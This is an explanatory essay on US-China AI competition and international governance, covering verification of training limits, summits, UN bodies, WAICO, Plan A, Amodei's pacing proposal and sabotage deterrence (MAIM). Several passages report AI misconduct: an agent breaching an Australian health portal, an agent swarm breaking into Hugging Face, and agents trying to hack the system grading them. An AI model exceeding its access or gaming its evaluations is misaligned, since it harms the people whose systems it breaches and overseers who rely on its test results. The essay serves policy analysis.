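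Training a frontier model resembles building nuclear missiles, because it takes large sites, a lot of electricity and equipment from a handful of suppliers. But a finished model is more like a germ, because it is easy to copy and hide, and can serve a hospital or an army. According to an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, nuclear material is also much easier to track than the components of AI, and private companies build AI, whereas states built the bomb. The American objection of 2001 would therefore apply even more strongly to AI.

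Limits on training should therefore be easier to verify than limits on use. A promise not to train a model above a certain size resembles a cap on missiles, while banning the use of AI for cyberattacks is more like banning biological weapons, and each side would mostly have to rely on spies, defectors and accidents to find out whether the other was complying. Training limits will become harder to verify as training becomes more efficient and needs fewer chips.

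### Why might governments refuse?

Chatham House, a British think tank, thinks enforceable agreements are politically untenable for both countries for now. In its view, China cannot accept checks that give third parties access to confidential training processes and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) reports that the old suspicion that safety talks are a way to contain China remains, and that a social media account linked to the state broadcaster has repeated it.

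The objection about weights is weaker than it looks, because DeepSeek and several other Chinese developers already publish the weights of many of their models. They do not publish their training data, full methods or unfinished models, some of which an inspector of training runs would need to see. Counting chips would not require access to any of these, but it would reveal how short of compute China is, or how many smuggled chips it has.

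Chatham House argues that the United States has no incentive to bind its industry through an international agreement because it can regulate at home if it wants to. This overlooks that an agreement could also restrain Chinese developers, which American law cannot do, but it describes the mood in Washington well enough. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* supports talks and voluntary norms but opposes binding commitments and "verifiable metrics" under any circumstances, for fear that the United States would slow down while a competitor did not. But the United States would need those metrics to find out whether the competitor was slowing down, so rejecting them makes that fear harder to relieve.

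People with arms control experience are also doubtful. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, brothers who founded the AI risk company Gladstone AI, interviewed leading negotiators and reported that they do not expect a US-China AI treaty. On a podcast hosted by Liron Shapira, Jeremie Harris called a treaty a non-starter because the Senate would have to ratify it. He also said the technology to confirm that China had stopped does not exist yet.

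The Senate is an obstacle to treaties, which need two-thirds of its votes, but other kinds of agreement can avoid that requirement. In 1972 Congress approved the first limits on American and Soviet missile launchers by ordinary majorities, and the September 2026 incident channel needed no vote. However, a president can more easily abandon an agreement that only a predecessor approved, and China would know this. The lack of verification technology is a more serious problem, and it affects every kind of agreement that limits development.

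The Harrises expect a disaster to change the politics. In their example, a rogue AI cuts off power to 93 million people for a month and kills two million, and Trump and Xi then negotiate directly. They want the United States to have the tools to enforce a deal ready by then. Chatham House also thinks that lasting rules may come only after a crisis, and Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University told Hindustan Times that even a joint working group might need "some accident or crisis". If they are right, the best time to develop verification methods is before anyone is willing to use them, because designing and testing a trusted chip would take far longer than leaders would have in an emergency.

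### Which limits need little access?

Governments that refuse inspections may still accept limits that they can check from a distance. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the American and Soviet disagreement over a complete ban on nuclear tests came down to how many on-site inspections to allow each year. Moscow offered three and Washington wanted seven. That summer they gave up on a complete ban and prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect without entering the other's territory. Underground tests, which were harder to tell from earthquakes, remained legal.

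A comparable agreement on AI might cap the size of the largest data centres, which satellites can see, or require both countries to register new advanced chips. Neither measure would give foreigners access to a model. But these measures would not reveal most of Wagman's warning signs, so each government would know roughly how fast the other could advance but not how close it was to danger.

States could also begin without any joint limit. Carnegie Endowment (2026) proposed "AI safety in parallel", in which each country improves safety at home because binding agreements are probably impossible for now. The Korea Times similarly calls for each side to see enough of the other's fears and precautions that suspicion does not become an excuse for recklessness. There is some common ground to build on. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* points out that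 California, New York and China all require companies to report serious AI incidents, in New York's case within about 72 hours.

These steps require little trust, but they don't create much confidence. According to figures from the research group Concordia AI in The Korea Times, China's research groups publish about 60% more papers a month on frontier AI safety than in mid-2025, but only five of the country's ten leading developers reported any safety test results with a release over the past year. An American official can read the papers but can't tell from them whether a laboratory follows them. Neither government is yet well placed to vouch for its own companies. Asia Society says that Beijing has no agency with clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier AI, and that America's new testing process is voluntary and incomplete.

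Analysts also disagree about the order of the steps. Brookings would begin with regular exchanges of information between technical experts, and discuss red lines only after these had restored minimal trust. Wagman would negotiate limits on AI immediately. The exchanges and negotiations could proceed together if the experts began by working on verification. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) argues that joint research is more dangerous in some areas than in others, because some work exposes secrets or advances dangerous capabilities. A method for counting chips or sealing a device reveals little about anyone's models, and both sides would trust it more if they had built it together.

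Nonzero's *The coming US-China rapprochement* expresses doubt that narrow deals between hostile powers will be enough as AI advances. The test ban partly supports this view. It ended most of the radioactive fallout, which was what the public feared, but the two superpowers went on testing underground for almost three decades, and their arsenals kept growing.

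## Which international institutions could ease the race?

States race for different reasons, and an institution that removes one reason may do nothing about the others. Four reasons matter here:

- Governments disagree about the risk. A government that thinks a catastrophe is unlikely will race even against a rival it trusts, and only convincing evidence would slow it down.
- They fear being misread. A rival could mistake an accident for an attack. Regular contact and common terms make this less likely.
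- They fear being cheated. A rival could promise restraint and carry on in secret, so they need verification.
- They fear being left without the benefits. The less a country would gain from another's success, the more reason it has to race. Sharing the technology reduces this fear.

Existing institutions deal mostly with states' disagreement about the risk and their fear of missing out, but none can check whether a state is cheating.

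| Body | Began | United States | China | Can it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | November 2023 | Takes part, but refused the Paris statement | Takes part | No |
| International AI Safety Report | May 2024 | Named an adviser for the first edition | Named an adviser for the first edition | No |
| Network of national AI safety institutes | November 2024 | Member | Not a member | No |
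| Council of Europe convention | September 2024 | Signed, not ratified | Not a signatory | Its parties, once it takes effect |
| UN scientific panel | August 2025 | Voted against appointing its members | Voted for | No |
| UN Global Dialogue | July 2026 | Sent an adviser | Took part | No |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | July 2026 | Not a member | Founder | Perhaps its members, but it has no power to inspect |

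### Who decides how dangerous AI is?

The governments at the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in England, commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and about 100 experts contribute. They published an interim edition in May 2024 and full editions in January 2025 and February 2026, which summarise research but do not recommend policies. The report seems to have had some influence in China. AI policy specialists at a closed discussion in July 2026 noted that its categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk now appear in Chinese AI law, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

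The UN General Assembly set up a similar body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 experts come from every region, serve for three years and answer to no government or company, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. Bengio co-chairs it with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. In a preliminary report published in July 2026, the panel warned that AI's capabilities are outpacing scientific understanding and that few methods exist for controlling highly autonomous systems. The co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence.

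Participants in the July discussion thought views of the risks were converging, partly because the two reports raise many of the same issues. But Bengio leads both reports, so the overlap between them is weaker evidence of convergence than it seems.

The UN panel also has the least authority in Washington, where it would matter most. When the General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, only the United States and Paraguay voted against. Trump doubts that the risk is as real as people claim, and a panel his government opposed is unlikely to change his mind, though it might persuade members of Congress and officials in other countries.

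Tony Oweke, a former UN negotiator on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that science can lead governments to act together when a panel balances scientific credibility with political legitimacy. He cites climate and biodiversity as examples. The climate panel dates from 1988, but global emissions kept rising for decades after most governments had accepted its findings, because each could gain by leaving the cuts to others. Two governments that agreed about the danger of AI could also keep racing if each expected the other to.

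### What have the summits and the UN Dialogue achieved?

The international AI summits have drifted away from safety, and their official titles have changed from "AI Safety Summit" to "AI Action Summit" to "AI Impact Summit". The Bletchley declaration of 2023, which both the United States and China signed, was about catastrophic risks from frontier AI. At Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish how they would handle severe risks. In Paris in February 2025, China and dozens of other countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. At India's summit in February 2026, the United States and China both endorsed a declaration that was mostly about spreading the benefits of AI through voluntary cooperation.

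The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance is wider still. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers. The United States sent a senior adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. Many governments seem to worry more about going without AI than about its dangers. In the consultations before the meeting, governments were the only group to rank building AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first, as Tanner and colleagues report.

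In their summary of the Geneva meeting, the co-chairs noted that views still differ on the scope, priorities and institutions of AI governance. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), the second Dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs, from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, must also lead talks on "common understandings" before a UN review that September. The Dialogue has no mandate to meet again after that. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, thinks these UN efforts cannot lead to binding rules.

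The summits and the Dialogue do little to stop Washington and Beijing from misreading each other, and a bilateral incident channel is better suited to that. Common safety tests could help more, because each government could then interpret the other's results. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began developing such tests in November 2024 with ten founding members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026) counts the network among the summits' most tangible results.

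The network's members have tested models together, but China is not a member. In July 2026 a Chinese state research academy launched its own international initiative on evaluating models. If the two groups develop different tests, American officials won't know what it means when a Chinese model passes. Sharing test methods reveals few secrets, so including China in the network, even as an observer, would pose relatively little risk to its members.

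### Does any treaty bind states?

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Countries that join the convention must ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The United States signed it under Biden. But the convention excludes national defence, and states need not apply it to work that protects their national security, so it leaves out most of the uses of AI over which states distrust each other.

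The treaty has also been slow to take effect. It needs five ratifications, and according to Magliveras, no state had ratified it by August 2026. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) sets out the treaty's text as part of a proposal that the EU join.

The newest treaty comes from China. Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, and by mid-August there were 38 founding members. No G7 or EU country is among them.

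WAICO mainly addresses the fear of being left without AI's benefits. Its tasks include matching countries that need AI with suppliers, training people, aligning standards and encouraging open-source development. Anna Sytnik, a Russian technology policy expert, writes in *Интеллектуальное большинство* (2026) that China has promised developing countries 5,000 training places and will give 30 countries a weather warning system. WAICO is also meant to deal with AI's risks, but it covers only civilian AI and has no inspectors.

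Each member has one vote on WAICO's Council. The Council decides by consensus or, if that fails, by two-thirds of the members present and voting, provided that two-thirds of all members attend. With 38 members, 26 would have to attend. If all 26 voted, 18 members, fewer than half of the total, could approve a decision.

The agreement takes effect once three countries ratify it. Magliveras warns that with three members, a single vote could carry a decision. That could happen only if one of the two members present abstained, because a two-thirds majority of two votes requires both. His broader worry that a very small membership would defeat the purpose of an international organisation is reasonable. China was the first to ratify, as Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) reported on 9 November. Russia's government accepted the agreement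 later that month, according to Vesti.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026). It is unclear whether a third country has followed.

Members may have unequal influence despite their equal votes. China hosts the headquarters and keeps the official record of who has joined. Sytnik points out that the agreement doesn't limit how much of the funding one donor can provide or create a permanent body of independent experts. Some participants in the July discussion dismissed WAICO as a public relations exercise, but The Business Times' *Waico* argues that it could shape how countries use AI without formal authority. A ministry whose staff trained in Shanghai on Chinese open models may well adopt Chinese standards even if no treaty requires it.

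### Could an agency inspect AI as the IAEA inspects nuclear sites?

No existing body deals with states' fear that others will cheat on an AI agreement. The most common proposal is an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons accept IAEA inspections and can get help with peaceful nuclear technology in return. An AI agency could offer chips and training to countries that opened their data centres to inspectors. The inspectors could count chips and install cameras, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests.

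The IAEA applies its lightest rules to the five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises, which let inspectors into only the civilian sites they choose. An AI agency would need to be strictest with the countries that have the most computing power. According to the UN panel, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%. If an agency treated these two countries as the IAEA treats the nuclear powers, it could count on inspecting only the remaining 10%. The IAEA also refers serious breaches to the UN Security Council, where both countries have a veto.

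International inspectors have one advantage over a rival's inspectors. Beijing might let a Brazilian or Swiss engineer into a building that it would never open to an American. But it would remember that American intelligence agencies used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to spy on its government in the 1990s. An international inspection agency would therefore need staff whom both sides had approved and equipment that sent no data out of the building.

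### Could rivals share a laboratory?

If rivals developed AI together, they would have no race to win. Supporters of a joint laboratory often cite CERN, the European centre for particle physics, which Finlay praises for seven decades of shared research. CERN publishes its results, and few of them have had immediate military or commercial value. Frontier AI has both kinds of value, so members of a joint laboratory would argue over who could use its models and for what. Each would also worry that its partners were running a better laboratory at home.

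*Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025), from Oxford's AI governance initiative, proposes a laboratory shared by "bridge powers", advanced countries other than the United States and China. It argues that these countries could pool enough compute to train frontier models within a few years, although they would probably need much more investment to keep up. It also notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than those two. This figure includes people who emigrated long ago, many of whom would have to give up very large salaries to return.

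Such a laboratory would reduce its members' fear of being left out, but it could add a competitor. In Armstrong and colleagues' example with full enmity, adding a third team that is as likely to win as the other two raises the average chance of disaster from 67% to 75%. But a laboratory that stayed a year behind and published its safety research would do little to speed up the race and might make it safer.

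### A halt or a slowdown?

Some proposals would stop the race before it reaches superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes a full draft treaty, under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, ban research that leads towards superintelligence, and monitor chips to verify compliance. People could keep using existing AI. According to the paper, the treaty would give up the American lead, could leak sensitive information through verification, and would hurt the AI industry and financial markets, but racing would be worse.

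The ban on research would be especially hard to enforce because a better training method can start as a few pages of notes, which are harder for inspectors to find than chips. The halt would last until AI development could proceed safely, and governments that disagree about the danger now would probably disagree about when it was safe to resume.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends a slowdown that it calls Plan A. It is a year-by-year scenario in which superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the project, explains the main steps:

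1. The United States and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips.
2. They trace existing chips through sales records and the power use of large data centres. The AI Futures Project expects them to find about 98.5%.
3. They move these chips to data centres that both countries can audit.
4. They let AI advance at an agreed rate, then pause in the mid-2030s, when it matches the best human experts, and use those systems to work on safety.

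Plan A addresses three of the four reasons for racing. Audits would reduce the fear of cheating. Companies would have to publish nearly everything about how they train models, so governments would be less likely to misread each other. The same openness would let other companies and countries catch up, which would spread the benefits.

The plan also tries to solve the problem, identified by Gan, that a pause becomes harder to keep as compute accumulates. If the deal broke down, each side could destroy the computers the other had built since the deal began. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains that the United States might therefore build new data centres in Mongolia and China might build them in Canada, where the rival could disable them without attacking the owner's territory.

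Plan A would help less if governments still disagree about the risk. One reader commented under the announcement that the scenario seems to assume American leaders will have adopted the AI safety community's way of thinking by 2028. The scenario also explains China's agreement more convincingly than America's. China would accept partly because it is losing and an enforced tie would improve its position, but an American president might refuse to give up the lead.

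Daniel Kokotajlo and his five co-authors put the chance that something like their plan will happen at between 5% and 20%. Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. He expects that slowing the United States would slow China too, because Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress.

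### Two countries or many?

Almost all of these plans start with the United States and China because the two countries have about 90% of the computing power in the leading AI supercomputers. Their companies also develop nearly all the leading general-purpose models, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*. A deal between them would cover most of the danger from frontier development, and no third government could veto it.

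Two governments can also move faster than 193. The UN panel found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, it would grow 4- to 11-fold in the 14 months between the Geneva Dialogue and the September 2027 review, by which time diplomats are due to have agreed on their priorities.

The first argument for including more countries is legitimacy, since an accident could harm people in countries that had no say in the rules. For example, a channel between the United States and China would not have warned Australia about the OpenAI agent that breached an Australian health portal. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in Shanghai that "every nation needs a seat at the table", as quoted in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

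An appeal to fairness would not persuade a superpower in a hurry to include other countries in a deal, but the superpower also needs those countries to make the deal work. A Taiwanese company makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, with machines from the Netherlands and memory from South Korea. Chinese companies already rent computing power abroad, so if the United States and China capped training only on their own territory, some training would move elsewhere.

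Plan A gives these countries a small part. Astral Codex Ten describes them as observers who barely vote and calls their inclusion "a nice gesture" that isn't strictly necessary. But the plan relies on Taiwan's chip factories, and on countries like Mongolia and Canada to host computers that a foreign power may destroy. Their governments would surely want something in return, probably at least a right to be consulted.

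As a compromise, a few leading states could negotiate an agreement and then open it to everyone, as they did with the partial nuclear test ban of 1963. The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom negotiated that treaty in under two weeks, after years of failed talks, and more than 100 countries joined. France and China did not, and they went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. Holdouts could do more damage in AI if they had enough chips to approach the frontier, so the countries that supply chips should take part in the negotiations from the beginning.

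Argentina and Brazil provide another example. Both had run secret nuclear programmes, and in 1991 they created a joint agency through which each country's inspectors visit the other's sites. They also signed an agreement with the IAEA, which inspects both. The two rivals could check each other without waiting for a global system, and the IAEA could reassure other countries that they were not covering for each other.

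International texts are usually vague because governments disagree, so a smaller forum helps only if its members want the same thing. Critics of large forums say they produce texts so vague that nobody objects. Several participants in the July discussion found the Geneva talks too abstract and doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much without cooperation between the United States and China. Small groups also produce vague texts, as Washington and Beijing did in September when they agreed on an incident channel without defining an incident.

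The right number of members therefore depends on the problem. Scientific panels and programmes that share AI's benefits work better with many members, and vague wording does them little harm. Verified limits on frontier development should start with the two leading countries and the main chip suppliers, and allow other countries to join.

### Do rival clubs make distrust worse?

The United States has its own group, Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. Pax Silica had 24 signatories by the end of June 2026, and its founding declaration is not binding. Participants in the July discussion feared that Pax Silica and WAICO together would encourage governments to see AI as a contest between two blocs.

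Clubs like these can create a security dilemma. American officials see a network of reliable suppliers, while Chinese officials see another attempt to cut China off. At the conference where he announced WAICO, Xi warned against stretching the idea of national security too far in AI, which The Business Times took as a rebuke to American policy. Washington in turn sees WAICO as an attempt to spread Chinese standards.

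Kazakhstan will be a test case because it belongs to both the American and Chinese systems. According to Sytnik, Washington has drafted a warning that countries in the American system could lose their place if they also join the Chinese one. If the draft became policy, governments that now talk to both sides would have to choose between them, and the United States and China would lose some of the few partners that know what each side fears.

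So far the clubs have done little visible harm. The United States and China agreed on their AI dialogue two months after the ceremony in Shanghai. Many countries also refuse to take sides. Only seven of the eleven members of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China, have signed the WAICO agreement. India, which wants to speak for developing countries itself, has not signed. Singapore belongs to Pax Silica but is considering an invitation to join WAICO.

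### What can middle powers do?

The UN panel found that most countries, including rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models or take a meaningful part in governing them. La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* argues that Europe cannot become independent of the United States and China while it lacks its own chips, infrastructure and models. This argument does not account for the Dutch company ASML, the only supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

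Middle powers would find it hard to use this leverage to slow both superpowers. The Netherlands already limits what ASML can sell to China, largely because Washington asked it to, and it depends on the United States for its defence. Cutting off American chipmakers would be a far bigger step. Middle powers could more easily offer to cooperate as part of a deal, for example by agreeing to ship chips only to registered data centres once Washington and Beijing had accepted the same rule.

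Third countries could also do work that neither superpower trusts the other to do, such as testing models, employing inspectors or holding sealed copies of training records. The European Union has some claim to this role, since more people in Pew's survey trusted it to regulate AI than trusted either superpower. South Korea is another candidate because it co-chairs the next UN Dialogue, belongs to the network of safety institutes, and makes much of the memory that AI chips need. Training neutral inspectors will take years, and South Korea could begin without waiting for the superpowers to agree to use them.

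## Would keeping a lead or threatening retaliation be safer than an agreement?

Verified limits on AI require both the United States and China to agree, and neither seems close to doing so. Two other strategies require less cooperation from a rival. A country can try to stay far enough ahead that it has time to be cautious, or it can threaten to sabotage any rival that tries to become dominant.

Anthropic's chief executive has made the most prominent recent case for the first strategy. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that developers must slow down because AI has begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and because the break-in at Hugging Face showed how a swarm of AI agents can attack targets nobody gave it. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage. He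 proposes three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, the same access as employees. They check how the company trains its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic has committed to this step whatever its competitors do.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
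3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Infobae's *CEO de Anthropic culpó a China de ser el “dilema más difícil* (2026) reports that the limits would cover military uses of biology and AI's ability to improve itself.

Amodei thinks that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He saw little point in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn how a dangerous system behaves, but they can learn a lot from today's models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, however, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposes a law that would include speed limits on AI's self-improvement.

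Amodei also wants the United States to stay ahead while it slows down. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the machines that make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. He also wants better protection against model theft and unauthorised distillation, according to the Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

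### How much time can a lead buy?

A leader with a comfortable margin can test its AI systems for longer without being overtaken, as in the formal models of races. But once it has used up that margin, it can't delay again without risking falling behind. According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei believes American companies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over Chinese projects.

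Suppose the lead is six months, and American companies go at half speed while Chinese companies continue at full speed. After a year, the Americans have made six months' progress and the Chinese twelve, so the lead is gone and the Americans have gained six extra months. Slowing down more gently would make the lead last longer but would not add any more time. Gaining an extra year or two therefore requires a lead of 12 to 24 months, unless China slows down too.

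An American slowdown might also slow China. *America First*, an online essay that describes itself as speculative, suggests that American companies could slow the whole frontier by coordinating among themselves, because foreign developers build on what American models have shown to be possible. If half of China's speed came from American progress, an American slowdown to half speed would cut China's to three-quarters. A six-month lead would then last two years and give American companies twelve extra months. Nobody knows how much of China's speed actually comes from American progress, and the essay proposes measuring it.

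Amodei would rather widen the lead. He believes his measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", as quoted in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*. But the swarm he fears could arrive within a year, so the United States would have to rely on its current lead against it.

It is also unclear how much chips improve models. Anthropic cites an analysis, reported by The Decoder, in which the Chinese chipmaker Huawei reaches only 4% of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2% in 2027. But Chinese models have stayed close to the frontier. Anthropic blames smuggling, rented foreign data centres and distillation. If it is right, closing these loopholes would matter more than tightening limits on direct sales.

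Many precautions do not need a long lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete demands of AI safety advocates would affect the race by perhaps 1–2%, and puts the American advantage in compute at about ten to one. Even a 2% loss would leave that advantage at 9.8 to one. Fear of China is therefore a poor reason to refuse these measures, though the estimate does not cover a delay of a year or two.

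Nothing forces a country that leads in AI to use its lead for safety, as Hegseth's orders to the armed forces show. Trump called the proposals for a slowdown part of a "SICK conspiracy", according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Chip controls without limits on American companies would lengthen the United States' lead, but those companies would still be racing each other.

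A growing lead may also frighten the country that is behind. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that if China's leaders thought American companies were close to AGI, they might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. He writes that a large American lead could look to China like "a closing window". Attacking Taiwan would harm China so much that more theft and hastier development seem likelier responses, but these would also make the race more dangerous.

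The telecoms analyst Xiang Ligang told Global Times that Amodei's proposal contradicts itself by asking for China's cooperation while trying to hold China back. A state can do both, as Washington did when it negotiated with Moscow during the Cold War while trying to stay ahead of it. But a government that expects the chip controls to continue whatever it does has little reason to accept limits.

### Would the threat of sabotage stop a race?

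In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make the opposite assumption about leads, that "superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities". They argue that one state's superintelligence would threaten the others whether or not it stayed under control. The others therefore have reason to wreck the project before it is finished, and a state that expects this should not begin. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that restrained the nuclear powers.

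A rival could climb a ladder of responses:

- spy on the developer
- secretly degrade its training runs, through hackers or insiders
- openly attack the cooling or power supply of its data centres with cyberweapons
- bomb the data centres
- threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI

Hendrycks and colleagues think bombing would probably be unnecessary. They compare secret sabotage to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges. They also argue that MAIM already describes the AI superpowers' position, because data centres are hard to protect. Burying one would make construction take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and spies and hackers could still get in.

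If they are right, both sides slow down, which is why Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not count MAIM as a form of racing. Whether the threat would work depends on what a state risks by ignoring it. Suppose that, compared with carrying on as before, success would leave a state 10 points better off and sabotage would leave it 2 points worse off. On average, the state gains by going ahead unless the chance of sabotage is above 10/12, or about 83%. For sabotage to happen, the rival must notice the project in time, be able to stop it and be willing to do so. If these three conditions are independent and equally likely, each needs a probability of about 94% for the threat to deter the state.

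Nuclear deterrence can work even when retaliation is far less likely, because the penalty is so much larger. If the bid risked a loss of 1,000 points, a 1% chance of retaliation would be enough to deter it. A victim of sabotage mostly loses time and money, and can try again. Hendrycks and colleagues can reply that states may also threaten wider hostilities, but a rival may doubt that anyone would start a war over a training run.

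A long project gives saboteurs several chances. If a rival that is willing to act has an 80% chance of noticing the project in any quarter and a 70% chance of then stopping it, its chance of stopping the project within 18 months is more than 99%. But if the state running the project thinks there is only a 50% chance that its rival would ever dare to attack, it will put the overall risk of being stopped at no more than 50%, however long the project lasts.

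The two sides would also need to agree on what counts as a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. Amodei says self-improvement is already starting across the industry. If companies hand over research to AI gradually, there may be no obvious moment to strike, and an attacker could easily act too early or too late.

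False alarms are likely when real bids are rare. A country's spies might watch 20 large projects, one of which is a real bid. If they recognise a real bid 90% of the time and mistake a harmless project for one 10% of the time, they will raise an average of 0.9 correct alarms and 1.9 false ones, so about two-thirds of the alarms will be wrong. An accident could also look like sabotage, unless a believable warning came first through an incident channel. Sabotage may itself cause an accident, if corrupted training data produces a system that behaves unpredictably once in use.

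Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also think the situation would become dangerously unstable if developers learned to protect their projects against hackers and other saboteurs, because only missiles would remain as a threat. AI that is good at finding software flaws could make this protection possible by helping developers repair their own systems.

Hendrycks and colleagues foresee some of these problems. To prevent misreading, they want governments to make clear which actions would bring which response. To limit the damage, they propose building data centres far from cities and developing better cyberweapons, so that nobody needs to resort to missiles. They suggest formal understandings against fortifying data centres, like the 1972 treaty in which the superpowers limited their missile defences. States could also use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, perhaps by AI systems that examine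 a site and report only whether anyone is building a forbidden model there.

These are sensible replies, but most of them require rivals to negotiate. Hendrycks and colleagues write that deterrence works "without lengthy treaty negotiations", yet the version they consider stable has inspections, agreed thresholds and possibly joint off-switches, which makes it close to an arms control agreement with sabotage as the penalty. They also do not expect the stand-off to last for decades, because states that want the benefits of better AI would have a reason to become more transparent.

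### What could go wrong with an agreement?

Agreements have their own dangers, including undetected cheating. Hendrycks and colleagues think a voluntary moratorium would fail because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid, and each side would suspect the other of secret work. A hidden site could escape notice for months, leaving a state that kept its word worse off than if it had never signed. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make verification central to their draft treaty to halt work towards superintelligence because they accept that the parties do not trust each other. A country can also limit its losses by keeping its chips and staff ready to restart quickly, but this readiness makes it easier for that country to cheat.

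An agreement may also reassure people too much. Inspectors could correctly report that nobody had broken the limit on chips, even though a better training method had made the limit meaningless. Good test scores don't prove that a model is safe either, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hack the system that graded them. Embedded evaluators would help because they would see how a company trains its models as well as the scores. Governments could also set an expiry date, so that they would have to check whether the limits still worked before renewing them. None of this helps if politicians treat signing the agreement as the end of the problem, which is a risk with any treaty that takes years to negotiate.

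Delay would do harm too. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Suppose a one-year delay led to 10 million deaths. In a world of about 8.2 billion people, it would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 0.12 percentage points. Someone who expects a smaller reduction, because the danger is already that low or because a year would not help, should oppose the delay. Fewer people would die because of the delay if limits applied only to the most capable new systems. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing AI, and hospitals could still do much more with current models.

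The objection that an agreement would concentrate power is harder to answer. Two governments that controlled the supply of chips could decide who was allowed to build advanced AI, and leading companies that set the pace together could protect their own position. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but asks whether the industry should regulate itself. He notes that Amodei's company is currently winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty opens some routes to authoritarian control, though they think it opens fewer than the present course does.

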